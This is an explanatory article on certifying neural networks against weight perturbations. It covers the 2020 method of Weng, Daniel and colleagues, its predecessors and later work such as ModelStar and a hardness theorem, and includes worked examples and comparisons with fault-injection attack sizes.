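# Certifying neural networks against weight perturbations: the work of Luca Daniel, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues

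## What it means to certify a network against changed weights

A neural network computes its answer from an input, such as an image, and a large set of numbers called weights, which it learns during training. Most work on the reliability of networks concerns changes to the input, but certification against weight perturbations keeps the input fixed and considers changes to the weights. It aims to prove that, for a given input, no change to the weights up to a stated size can alter the network's answer.

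*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gave a fast method for computing such a size. Tsui-Wei Weng of MIT and Pu Zhao of Northeastern University contributed equally. Their co-authors were Sijia Liu and Pin-Yu Chen of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Xue Lin of Northeastern, and Luca Daniel, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, who is listed last, as the senior researcher usually is. Daniel came to the subject from numerical methods. His staff profile at MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, *Luca Daniel*, lists the robustness of deep networks among the applications of his work, along with radio-frequency circuits and magnetic resonance scanners.

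Weng, Daniel and their colleagues had two reasons to study changes to weights. An attacker who can tamper with a device's memory can slightly change the weights of one layer so that the network mislabels chosen images but classifies the rest as before. Weights also change without an attack when a network is quantized, which means rounding them to a small, evenly spaced grid of values that needs few bits.

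### A network small enough to check by hand

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. In the networks discussed here, the neuron then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

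In a small example, an image of a cat has two pixels, with brightness 2 and 1. The network has one hidden layer with a "cat" neuron and a "dog" neuron, and no biases. The cat neuron has weights 1 and −0.5, so its pre-activation is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The dog neuron has weights −1 and 1, so its pre-activation is −2 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The last layer outputs these values as the two class scores, so cat scores 1.5, dog scores 0, and the margin is 1.5.

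Now suppose each of the four hidden-layer weights can change by up to ε in whichever direction reduces the margin most. Lowering both of the cat neuron's weights by ε reduces its pre-activation by 3ε, with 2ε coming through the brighter pixel and ε through the other. Raising both of the dog neuron's weights by ε increases its pre-activation by 3ε. This has no effect on the dog score at first, because ReLU returns zero while the pre-activation is negative. Once ε passes 1/3, the dog score starts to rise and the margin shrinks twice as fast. The margin reaches zero at ε = 5/12, or about 0.417. This is the true radius for this image, the perturbation size at which the answer can first change.

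### The problem in general

Real networks have far too many weights for this kind of bookkeeping, but the question stays the same, and Weng and colleagues state it as a minimization. Fix an input and its class c. Write f(j, V) for the score of class j when the network runs with weights V. The perturbation box of size ε is the set of all weight settings in which no perturbed weight differs from its original value by more than ε. The quantity of interest is the worst margin anywhere in the box:

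m(ε) = the minimum, over all V in the box, of f(c, V) − max f(j, V), where j runs over the classes other than c.

If m(ε) is positive, the network's answer on that input stays the same for every weight setting in the box. Ideally, a certification method would find the largest ε for which this holds.

The box allows all the perturbed weights to change at once, each in its own worst direction, so the guarantee is strong but the certified radius is small. In the example, changing the weights by ε moved a pre-activation by 3ε. If a neuron receives a thousand inputs of size 1, its pre-activation can move by 1,000ε, because a thousand small errors may all push it in the same direction. A whole layer can therefore have a small radius even if any single weight in it could tolerate a much larger change on its own. The box may cover one layer or several. Weng and colleagues treat one layer first and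 keep the biases fixed, though they note that the analysis extends to perturbed biases.

The definition applies to one input at a time. Each image has its own margin and its own radius, and a cat photographed in poor light may have a much smaller margin than one photographed clearly. To cover a hundred images, one has to compute a hundred radii and take the smallest, and that radius still guarantees nothing about any other image. In their introduction, the authors describe a region within which networks "will maintain the accuracy". This wording is looser than the definition supports, because accuracy is a property of a whole collection of images. They also argue that radii on training images give useful guidance about unseen images from the same source. That seems reasonable, but it is a statistical expectation, not a proof.

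A certificate guarantees that weight changes within the certified radius won't change the network's answer, but it doesn't establish that the original answer was right. The paper uses c in one place for the class that the network predicts and in another for the true label. These are the same when the network classifies the image correctly. When it misclassifies the image, taking c as the true label makes the margin negative before any weight has changed, so there is nothing to certify. If c is instead the predicted class, a wrong answer can have a valid certificate, and a network that classified every cat as a dog by a wide margin could have large certified radii.

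### Certificates, attacks and random noise

Nobody expects to compute the radius exactly for networks of useful size, so the practical question is what kind of evidence about it is available.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the network's answer on a stated input. When the set is a box of size ε, a method's certified radius is the largest ε for which it can complete the proof. This is a lower bound on the true radius and may be much smaller. If a method could prove the toy network safe only up to 0.3, its proof would be correct, but it would not show that the network is also safe between 0.3 and 0.417.

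A successful attack gives an upper limit on the true radius. Shifting all four weights of the toy network by 0.5 in the harmful directions lowers the cat score to 0 and raises the dog score to 0.5. The answer flips, so the true radius cannot be larger than 0.5. A failed attack does not prove that the network is safe, since a better one might succeed. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) make this point about changed inputs in *CNN-Cert*. They describe tests in which researchers choose the attacks used against a defence as "game-based" evaluation, and note that later attacks, adapted to the defence, broke many defences that had passed. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) distinguishes certified regions in the space of weights from what it studies, the smallest weight change that breaks the answer.

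Random noise is the test that people reach for first, and on the true radius it is the least informative of the three. Suppose one tests the toy network by moving each of the four weights by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5. Harmful settings certainly exist in that box, as the attack just showed. But they fill only one part in 1,536 of it, tucked into the corner where all four errors conspire. A run of a thousand random trials would come back clean slightly more than half the time. With thousands of weights instead of four, the harmful corner can be so small a share of the box that no feasible number of trials would hit it. A clean run therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper limit on the true radius. (A trial that does flip the answer is a different matter; it counts as a successful attack, found by luck.)

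Noise tests can still be useful. If the hardware really does produce small independent errors, its owner wants to know about the typical case, and a box certificate may be far too pessimistic a guide to that. The certificate covers the worst case instead. Chen, the paper's fourth author, said in TechTalks' *Robust AI* (2019) that "robustness is about worst-case scenario performance."

### The earlier work on changed inputs

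The 2020 method adapts tools that Weng, Daniel and various collaborators had built over the two preceding years for a related problem, in which the weights stay fixed and the input changes. That problem comes from adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network's answer changes. As with weight changes, the goal is to find the largest radius within which no change alters the answer, and the exact value is slow to compute. Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

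In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gained speed by settling for a certified radius that may be smaller than the true one. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and uses them to bound how far the class scores can move. On small networks, its certified radii were within a factor of two to three of Reluplex's exact values, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster. It also handled networks with over 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. The paper also proves that, for one common way of measuring input changes, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within even a logarithmic factor (in the number of neurons) of the true radius unless P = NP. Fast-Lin's accuracy on the networks tested is therefore not guaranteed on others. CLEVER, an earlier tool from Weng and collaborators,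 gave a score close to the true radius but without any proof, so it is an estimate and not a certificate in the terms used above.

Fast-Lin requires a neuron's upper and lower lines to be parallel. CROWN, introduced the same year by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, lets their slopes differ to suit each neuron, which raised certified radii by up to 26%. CROWN also extended the approach from ReLU to smooth functions such as the sigmoid. CNN-Cert, by Boopathy and colleagues, then extended it to image networks with convolutional layers, pooling layers and residual blocks. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and CNN-Cert exploits this repetition to run up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin and 11 times faster than CROWN, with similar or better bounds. Its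 first author, Akhilan Boopathy, was an MIT undergraduate whose research project Daniel supervised, according to MIT SuperUROP's *Akhilan Boopathy*. Weng (2020) groups all of these tools under input perturbations in *Evaluating robustness of neural networks*, a doctoral thesis that Daniel advised.

Daniel spoke publicly about this work while it was under way, at an MIT symposium on 20 November 2018. The programme, MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2018), lists his talk as "Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks". His colleague Aleksander Madry, who opened the symposium, said in the interview MIT News' *3Q* that Daniel was working on "a way to measure the resilience of a deep learning system" where it matters most. He added that users need to be able to measure the reliability of each of a model's outputs. Madry's description fits the papers,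 which always measure a single output on a single input. Daniel's published statements on weights in particular are joint ones with his co-authors. They describe the 2020 paper as a first step and cite a 2017 study that had already tested experimentally how changed weights affect convolutional networks, so the new contribution was the proof.

### What changes when the weights move

The 2020 paper reuses its predecessors' straight-line bounds on ReLU, their procedure for carrying bounds forward layer by layer, and most of their proof. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their minimization has a form similar to the one for changed inputs. This is right for a single perturbed layer, because the input and earlier layers are fixed, so the values arriving at the perturbed layer are known constants. The uncertain weights multiply those constants, just as fixed weights multiply an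 uncertain input in the older problem.

When two or more layers are perturbed, the problem no longer resembles certification against changed inputs. An uncertain weight in one layer makes that layer's output uncertain, and the next layer multiplies that output by another uncertain weight. The authors describe the layers as "coupled" and say that this makes bounds harder to derive. They cite only the known result about changed inputs to show that exact certification is difficult.

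Six years later, Wurm (2026) proved a theorem about the weights themselves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. When unknowns multiply each other, deciding whether some setting of the weights in the box makes a network produce a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Theorists believe that problem is harder than the NP-complete ones. The result holds even if the input is fixed, the network has no ReLUs, or the box shrinks as the network grows. "Certified parameter robustness is not the input-space problem with a larger box", Wurm writes, and exact tools built for changed inputs cannot be extended to changed weights by adding the weights as extra variables.

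However, the proof doesn't cover the fully connected networks that Weng and colleagues analyse in the 2020 paper. It requires at least some stored weights to serve two connections at once, as in convolutional layers, while in a fully connected network every connection has its own weight. Wurm leaves the question open for these networks, so it is still unknown how hard exact certification is for them when weights in several layers change at once. Wurm also leaves open the case of a single uncertain weight combined with a range of possible inputs. Computing a certified lower limit doesn't require an answer to these questions, only bounds that are safe and quick to compute.

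## How the certified radius is computed

Weng and colleagues bound the class scores in two stages. They first compute the range of pre-activations that the changed weights can produce in their own layer, then propagate those ranges through the later layers to the class scores. If only one layer's weights change, the first stage is exact, so all the inaccuracy comes from the second.

### From changed weights to a changed input

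Suppose that only the weights of layer N change. The numbers entering that layer are then known constants, a₁, a₂ and so on. A neuron in that layer multiplies them by its weights and adds up the products. If each weight moves by up to ε, the sum moves by at most εA, where

A = |a₁| + |a₂| + …

The sum moves by exactly Aε when every error pushes it in the same direction. In the cat example, the pixels had brightness 2 and 1, so A was 3 and the shift was 3ε.

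In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own weights, so the pre-activations can shift independently, each by any amount between −εA and εA. This leaves the older problem of changed inputs, applied only to the later layers, with the pre-activations at layer N as their input. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) likewise computes the range of a single perturbed layer exactly for a fixed input, and gives only an outer bound when several layers change. In a convolutional layer, one weight feeds many neurons, so their shifts are linked. Treating the shifts as independent is still safe, but it includes combinations that cannot occur.

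Input perturbations can also be translated into weight perturbations. If a layer's input is the constant 1, perturbing its weights makes the pre-activations range over a box, and a suitable choice of weights can put that box anywhere. Certifying one perturbed layer exactly is therefore as hard as certifying against changed inputs.

The 2020 paper overstates this difficulty. It states that "there does not exist a polynomial time algorithm" for exact robustness, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, and cites *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues. But *Reluplex* describes the verification problem as NP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP. Most theorists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. Weng and colleagues had included this condition in their own hardness theorem in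 2018. The practical conclusion still holds, since no fast exact method is known.

### Two lines around each ReLU

The later layers would be easy to handle without ReLU, because a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. So the method replaces ReLU by straight lines. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation y lies somewhere between l and u. If l is at least zero, ReLU leaves y alone, and if u is at most zero, the output is zero. Neither case costs any accuracy. When l is negative and u is positive, the method uses

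s·y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ s·(y − l), with slope s = u/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over this range, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. For l = −1 and u = 3, both lines have slope 3/4. At y = −1, the true output is 0, while the lower line gives a bound of −0.75.

A backward pass then turns these lines into a bound on a class score. The score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. For a lower bound, one replaces each output that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line, because those replacements make the score as small as the lines permit. This gives a weighted sum of that layer's pre-activations, which are themselves weighted sums of the outputs one layer further back. One multiplies out, collects the new coefficients, picks lines by sign again, and continues back to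 layer N. The result has the form

score of class c ≥ k + v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + …,

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the pre-activations at layer N and the other numbers are known. Each of these pre-activations can move by εA in the harmful direction, so the lowest possible value of the right-hand side is

L(c) = (its value at the original weights) − εA(|v₁| + |v₂| + …).

The same method gives an upper bound U(j) on the score of a rival class j, with the choice of lines reversed and a plus sign before εA.

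Weng and colleagues prove this for a wider family of perturbations, in which a p-norm limits the change to each neuron's weights. They use Hölder's inequality, by which the absolute value of δ₁a₁ + δ₂a₂ + … is at most the p-norm of the δ values times the q-norm of the a values, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The perturbation box is the case p = ∞ and q = 1, where the q-norm of the a values is the sum A. The bounds are explicit formulas, so computing them doesn't require an optimization solver.

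The lines depend on l and u, which the method must compute for every ReLU after layer N. At layer N, l and u are the original pre-activation minus εA and plus εA. For each later layer, the method computes them by treating that layer's neurons as the network's outputs and running the same backward pass. For the version with changed inputs, Zhang and colleagues report that the whole computation takes on the order of m²n³ operations for a network of m layers with n neurons each.

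The network's answer is safe at a given ε if L(c) is greater than U(j) for every rival class j. One cannot usually solve this for ε directly, because ε also affects the slopes of the lines. The method therefore uses bisection, trying a larger ε when the test succeeds and a smaller one when it fails, until the result is precise enough. Each successful test proves that the answer is safe for that ε and for every smaller box, so a poor search could make the certified radius smaller than necessary but could not make it invalid.

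### A worked network

An example network has input (1, 1), two hidden neurons, two classes and no biases. The first hidden neuron has weights 1 and 1, so its pre-activation is 2. The second has weights 1 and −1, so its pre-activation is 0. Class 1, the correct class, has weights 1 and 1 on the hidden outputs, so its score is 2. Class 2 has weights 0.5 and 0, so its score is 1 and the margin is 1.

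Now perturb the first layer. Here A = 2, so the first pre-activation lies between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε. It stays positive for every ε below 1, and ReLU leaves it alone. The second lies between −2ε and 2ε. Its slope is 2ε/4ε = ½, so its lower line is y/2. Both hidden outputs count positively towards class 1, which gives

L(1) = (2 − 2ε) + ½(−2ε) = 2 − 3ε,

U(2) = ½(2 + 2ε) = 1 + ε.

The difference is 1 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.25. (The slope happens to be ½ for every ε, so this example needs no bisection.)

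The true radius is four times as large. The margin equals the second hidden output plus half the first. The worst perturbation of size ε lowers the first hidden output to 2 − 2ε and leaves the second at zero, so the margin is 1 − ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1. Both classes then score zero, and a tie counts as a failure because the definition requires a positive margin.

Half of this loss, a factor of two, comes from bounding each class separately. The bound on class 1 is computed with the first hidden output at its lowest and the bound on class 2 with it at its highest, but no single setting of the weights produces both. Weng and colleagues had already given the remedy for Fast-Lin in 2018, which is to subtract the rival class's last-layer weights from those of the correct class and bound the margin as one quantity. In the example, the differences are 0.5 and 1, the bound becomes 1 − 2ε,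 and the certified radius rises to 0.5. The 2020 paper states its condition with separate bounds, although the remedy works equally well for weight perturbations.

The other factor of two comes from the linear relaxation. The lower line lets the second hidden output fall to −ε, which no ReLU can produce. Other lines are possible. As Zhang and colleagues point out, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below ReLU. For the worked network, the choice changes the certified radius a great deal:

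| Slope of the lower line | Separate bounds | Margin as one quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| ½ (the 2020 method) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.333 |

A flat line is best here because all that matters about the second neuron is that its output cannot be negative. In other networks a steeper line can be better, and it is hard to tell in advance which slope is best. CROWN picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between the line and ReLU. In this example the three slopes leave equal areas, and CROWN breaks the tie by choosing slope 1, the worst of the three.

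If only the last layer is perturbed, the numbers entering it are still 2 and 0, so each score can move by up to 2ε, and the difference between the bounds is (2 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε. The certified radius is again 0.25, but this time it is also the true radius, because no ReLU follows and each class has its own weights in the last layer, so both worst cases can happen together. The method gives the same certified radius to two layers whose true radii are 1 and 0.25. A ranking of layers by certified radius may therefore partly reflect how loose the bounds are at each layer, not just how fragile the layers are.

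### When two layers change at once

With two perturbed layers, the numbers entering the second one are no longer constants. Suppose a weight w has an error δ and the hidden output h that it multiplies has an error η. The product is then

(w + δ)(h + η) = wh + wη + δh + δη.

The last term multiplies two unknowns, so it is not linear in the errors. The backward pass works only with linear functions, so it cannot go through this layer as it stands.

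At this point, Weng and colleagues switch from lines to plain intervals. The single-layer formulas, followed by ReLU, give a range for each hidden output entering the second perturbed layer. To find the lowest value of a neuron in that layer, the method takes the lowest sum that the original weights could produce from those ranges, then subtracts ε times the sum of the largest possible hidden outputs to allow for the changed weights. To find the highest value, it takes the highest sum and adds the same term. From there to the scores, the method passes on only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Weng and colleagues note that ε may differ between layers.

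The printed formula for the lowest value adds one part of the ε term that it should subtract, probably because of a misprint. In the worked network with ε = 0.1, it would give a lower bound of 1.98 on class 1's score, but some weights in the box bring the score down to 1.62. The calculation below uses the correct sign.

With both layers of the worked network perturbed, the first hidden output lies between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε and the second between 0 and 2ε. The largest values add up to 2 + 4ε. The bounds are

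L(1) = (2 − 2ε) − ε(2 + 4ε) = 2 − 4ε − 4ε²,

U(2) = (1 + ε) + ε(2 + 4ε) = 1 + 3ε + 4ε².

Their difference is 1 − 7ε − 8ε², which reaches zero at ε = 1/8. The true radius comes from the worst case, in which class 1's weight on the first hidden output falls to 1 − ε and class 2's rises to ½ + ε, while that output is at its lowest value, 2 − 2ε, and the second output is zero. The margin is then (½ − 2ε)(2 − 2ε), which reaches zero at ε = 1/4.

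Part of the gap here also comes from bounding each class separately. Bounding the margin as one quantity would raise the certified radius from 0.125 to about 0.159. The rest of the gap arises because the interval step uses the first hidden output's lowest value when applying the original weight, but its highest value when allowing for the error in that weight. Using the same value in both places, together with the single bound on the margin, gives exactly 1/4. Deeper networks have no such easy fix. Plain intervals do not track which neurons depend on the same earlier weights, so at every layer they combine extremes that cannot occur together.

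The same year, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) presented a more general treatment in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. Xue Lin co-wrote both papers. Their software library, auto_LiRPA, computes linear bounds for almost any network without a new derivation for each design. It represents a network as a graph of operations. The inputs and weights are the starting nodes, and the user can declare any of them uncertain. The backward pass runs from the output to the starting nodes, using a separate rule for linear bounds for each type of operation.

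Perturbed weights then need only one extra rule, to bound the product of two uncertain numbers, w and h. A simple one uses their lowest possible values, w₀ and h₀. Since (w − w₀)(h − h₀) cannot be negative, wh is at least w₀h + h₀w − w₀h₀, which is linear in w and h. Bounds of this type can reach the true radius of 1/4 in the worked network if they use a flat lower line for ReLU and a single bound on the margin.

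Xu and colleagues used this to train networks rather than to certify them against faults. They trained small image classifiers so that the training loss provably stays low when the weights change slightly, to test the idea that such "flat" solutions work better on new data. Accuracy tended to improve, especially with very large training batches, but they could not rule out that side effects of the training objective caused the improvement.

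### How hard the exact answer is

Better rules can tighten the bounds, but the 2026 theorem by Wurm limits what exact methods can achieve. Wurm proved that certification against uncertain weights is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This means it is one of the hardest problems in the class of problems that amount to solving polynomial systems in real numbers.

The proof builds a network whose uncertain weights represent the unknowns. It starts from a version of the polynomial problem that is already known to be complete, in which each unknown lies in a short interval and each equation has the form a + b = c or a × b = 1. The network's input is the constant 1, so a neuron with a single incoming weight outputs that weight, and each unknown gets one such neuron. An equation a + b = c is a linear condition on three outputs. For a × b = 1, Wurm adds a weight q and uses it on two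 connections. The first multiplies a by q, and the second multiplies the constant 1 by q, which outputs q itself. Requiring the first output to equal 1 and the second to equal b forces a × b = 1. The network can therefore meet all the conditions exactly when the equations have a solution.

None of these neurons needs a ReLU. With fixed weights and a range of inputs, the standard verification questions about such a network are linear programs, which computers solve in polynomial time. When the weights are uncertain, the difficulty comes entirely from multiplying unknowns together. The problem stays hard even with narrow tolerances, because the intervals in the starting problem can already be very short. Wurm also proves the corresponding result for ReLU networks and the certifier's question, which is whether every weight setting in the box is safe. Many exact verifiers translate a network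 into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For uncertain weights, no such translation of reasonable size works in general unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP.

The theorem doesn't affect the fast bounds, since they aren't meant to be exact. The construction also shows why the proof doesn't cover the fully connected networks of the 2020 paper. If q could be used in only one connection, nothing would link it to b, and the network could apparently express only interval conditions. The case of a single uncertain parameter remains open. Wurm thinks it is probably NP-hard and probably easier than the general problem, but has proved neither.

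## How much change the certificate covers, and what hardware faults do

A certified radius protects a network only if attackers and faults change the weights by less than that radius. Weng and colleagues compared their radii with an attack that had helped motivate their work, the fault sneaking attack, which Pu Zhao had published with other colleagues in 2019. It tampers with memory to make small changes to one layer, so that the network mislabels only chosen images.

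### Certified radii and attack sizes

The test used fully connected networks with ten layers and four collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), MNIST-Fashion (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The attack changed one of the last four layers at a time. It was not perfectly stealthy, since accuracy fell from 97.8% to about 94% on MNIST and from 56.7% to between 50.2% and 51.5% on CIFAR-10. The table compares the certified radius with the largest change that the attack made to any weight.

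| | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified | 0.000002 | 0.000026 | 0.0003 | 0.0083 |
| MNIST, attack | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| MNIST-Fashion, certified | 0.000002 | 0.000024 | 0.00033 | 0.0117 |
| MNIST-Fashion, attack | 0.025 | 0.0306 | 0.0351 | 0.11 |
| SVHN, certified | 0.000004 | 0.000056 | 0.0008 | 0.035 |
| SVHN, attack | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.102 |
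| CIFAR-10, certified | 0.000004 | 0.00005 | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
| CIFAR-10, attack | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.15 |

On MNIST, the attack's largest change is about 9 times the certified radius at layer 10, the output layer, and about 21,000 times at layer 7. The other datasets follow the same pattern. Every attack went beyond the certified radius, so the results are consistent with the certificates, but the certificates offer no protection against this attack. At layer 7 on MNIST, they rule out only attacks that change each weight by at most two millionths.

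The true radius lies between the two figures. At the output layer, the bounds are exact, so the true radius equals the lower figure and the factor of 9 must come from the attack. That is plausible, since the attack must produce particular wrong labels without changing the labels of other images, which takes larger changes than flipping a single answer requires. At layer 7, the attack probably also makes larger changes than necessary, but the bounds are loose too, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes to the gap. The table also gives only one certified figure per layer, although each image has its own radius.

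### What tighter bounds recover

Computing tighter bounds is one way to find out how much the loose ones matter, and *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) does this with star sets. A star set consists of a centre point, a list of directions, and linear inequalities that limit how far one can move from the centre along those directions. For a perturbed layer, the centre is the layer's normal output, and each uncertain weight adds one direction, which describes how the output shifts when that weight changes.

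A later layer of weighted sums transforms the centre and the directions without losing accuracy. If a ReLU's pre-activation can have either sign, the method adds a new unknown for the ReLU's output. This unknown must be at least zero, at least the pre-activation, and at most the upper line of the 2020 method. Finally, a linear program searches the set for a point where a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, and the answer is safe if there is none.

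The 2020 method can use only one lower line for each ReLU, while a star set keeps both the flat line and the steep one. The star set method also tests the margin directly instead of bounding each class separately. On the worked network from the previous section, with the first layer perturbed, these two differences raise the certified radius from 0.25 to the true radius of 1.

One direction per weight would be unmanageable for a layer with 800,000 weights. But each weight in a fully connected layer affects only one neuron, so ModelStar can merge the directions into one per neuron without losing anything. When a second layer changes too, ModelStar puts the products of unknowns into a plain box but keeps the directions inherited from the first layer. The 2020 method discards those directions.

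Zubair and colleagues compared the methods on 200 images, using a network with five hidden layers that classifies MNIST digits. They expressed the perturbation as a percentage of the layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weights. When the whole first layer was perturbed by 0.03% of its range, ModelStar verified 189 images and the 2020 method verified 52. When the third and fourth layers were perturbed together, ModelStar verified all 200 images at some perturbation sizes where the 2020 method verified none.

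The single-layer comparison included a third method, by Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. Pin-Yu Chen co-wrote this paper as well as the 2020 one. Its bound is a single product. As before, each pre-activation in the perturbed layer moves by at most εA. Each later hidden layer can magnify that error by at most its largest row sum, meaning the largest total of absolute weights entering any one of its neurons. The last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights. The margin therefore shrinks by at most

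εA × (the largest row sum of each hidden layer in between) × (the sum of the output-weight differences).

Tsai and colleagues wanted a bound simple enough to use in training and in theory, and they criticised the 2020 certificate for its extra computation. On the worked network, their bound is 1 − 3ε, which gives a radius of 0.333. This is slightly better than the 2020 method's 0.25 because their formula treats the margin as one quantity. But the formula doesn't account for which ReLUs are switched off or which errors cancel, and the resulting looseness multiplies with each additional layer.

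A later comparison on 100 images shows the effect. In the one setting that Tumlin and colleagues report, ModelStar verified 69 images and the 2020 method verified 13. The NNV software's documentation, *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*, gives the results for the other settings. The network has the same layer sizes as before, and layer 6 is the output layer.

| Perturbed layer | Size (% of weight range) | ModelStar | 2020 method | Tsai and colleagues |
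|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 69 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 92 | 41 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The three methods tie at the output layer because there is no ReLU to approximate. Each subtracts 2εA from the margin, which is exactly the largest reduction that any weights in the box can cause. For the other 17 images, some weights in the box remove the positive margin, so no better method could verify them.

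In the hidden layers, the size of ModelStar's lead depends heavily on the perturbation chosen. At layer 4 the two leading methods are almost level at 0.1%, and far apart at 0.2%. The counts can make a moderate difference in radius look dramatic. The 2020 method certified 99 images up to 0.1%, while ModelStar failed on 31 at 0.2%, so for at least 30 images ModelStar's radius is less than twice as large. That is a useful gain, but nothing like the factor of thousands between certificate and attack in the 2020 test. (The networks differ, so this doesn't settle how much of that factor comes from loose bounds.)

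The comparison has other limits. The code for the 2020 method was missing from its published repository, so Zubair and colleagues wrote their own version from the paper. The misprint in the two-layer formula cannot explain the poor two-layer results, because copying it would have made the 2020 method verify too many images. But a version that follows the paper bounds each class separately, a weakness that a small change would remove. Both comparisons come from overlapping teams that develop ModelStar.

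ModelStar usually takes longer than the 2020 method. It was about as fast or faster when an early layer of the MNIST network changed, but slower for later layers and for pairs of layers. VGG19 is a large image classifier whose first fully connected layer has over 100 million weights. When that layer changed by 0.01% of its range, ModelStar verified 15 of 20 images and the 2020 method verified 8, though ModelStar took about twice as long in some cases. At 1%, it needed two hours per image.

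### Are earlier layers more vulnerable?

Weng and colleagues concluded from their attack experiment that "a shallower layer is more vulnerable", meaning a layer closer to the input. Their certified radii also shrink toward the input, by a factor of about 4,000 between layers 10 and 7 on MNIST. But they attribute this to the bounds, which loosen as they pass through more layers, so the shrinkage is not evidence that the network's shallower layers are more vulnerable. The true radius at layer 7 could be anything from 0.000002 to 0.042. At layer 10 it is 0.0083, which is inside that range, so layer 7 might be more robust than layer 10.

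On SVHN, by contrast, the attack succeeded at layer 7 without changing any weight by more than 0.023, while the certified radius at layer 10 is 0.035. If both figures apply to the same images, layer 7 is more fragile than layer 10, however loose the bounds are. The same holds for layer 8. Weng and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it supports their conclusion better than the falling radii do.

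The attack sizes are separate evidence, because they don't depend on the bounds. They shrink with every layer closer to the input in all four datasets, though only by a factor of 1.7 to 4.4 overall. Much of that drop comes between layers 10 and 9. An output layer for ten classes has only ten neurons, so the attacker may just have fewer weights over which to spread the change. The attack also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible change at each layer.

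The 2017 study by Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman, which Weng and colleagues cite, supports the same conclusion. According to Zubair and colleagues, the researchers added random noise to all the weights of one layer at a time and found that noise in lower layers reduced accuracy more. This is evidence about typical errors, and the worst case could be different.

ModelStar's results on a convolutional network show that certified radii are unreliable for ranking layers. All 20 test images were certified safe up to 0.5% of the weight range in the first convolutional layer and 0.2% in the second, but only up to about 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03% in the next three. The later layers look weaker, but Zubair and colleagues attribute this mainly to their own method. From the third layer on, it merges directions to save memory, which loses accuracy in convolutional layers. The number of weights whose changes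 can combine also grows, from 72 in the first layer to 73,728 in the fifth.

Earlier layers probably tolerated less change in the networks in the 2020 test, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule. Attackers may still prefer late layers. Weng and colleagues note that fault sneaking attacks usually target them because attacks there are easier to hide.

### Faults that fit in a box

A perturbation box describes hardware in which every weight may be wrong, but only slightly. Some analog chips come close to this. They store weights as physical properties of devices, such as the adjustable electrical resistance of a memristor, and calculate directly in the memory. No device takes exactly the intended value, so the manufacturer can write a weight, measure it, and rewrite it until the error falls below a tolerance. If that tolerance is smaller than the certified radius, the certificate applies.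 Zubair and colleagues suggest using certified radii to choose the tolerance.

The worst case matters here because, they report, a 2022 study by Yan and colleagues found that even minor device variations can then cause large losses of accuracy. But the published tests perturb one or two layers, while on a real analog chip many layers are imprecise at once. A certificate also covers only errors within its tolerance, so it no longer holds if the devices later drift outside that tolerance.

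A fault in digital memory can flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. In a common 8-bit format, each weight is stored as a whole number of equal steps, and the largest weight or bias in the layer is 127 steps from zero. Rounding a weight to this format moves it by at most half a step, while flipping its lowest bit moves it by one step. Flipping each higher bit moves the weight twice as far as the one before. The highest bit determines the sign, and flipping it moves the weight by 128 steps, turning 85 into −43, for example.

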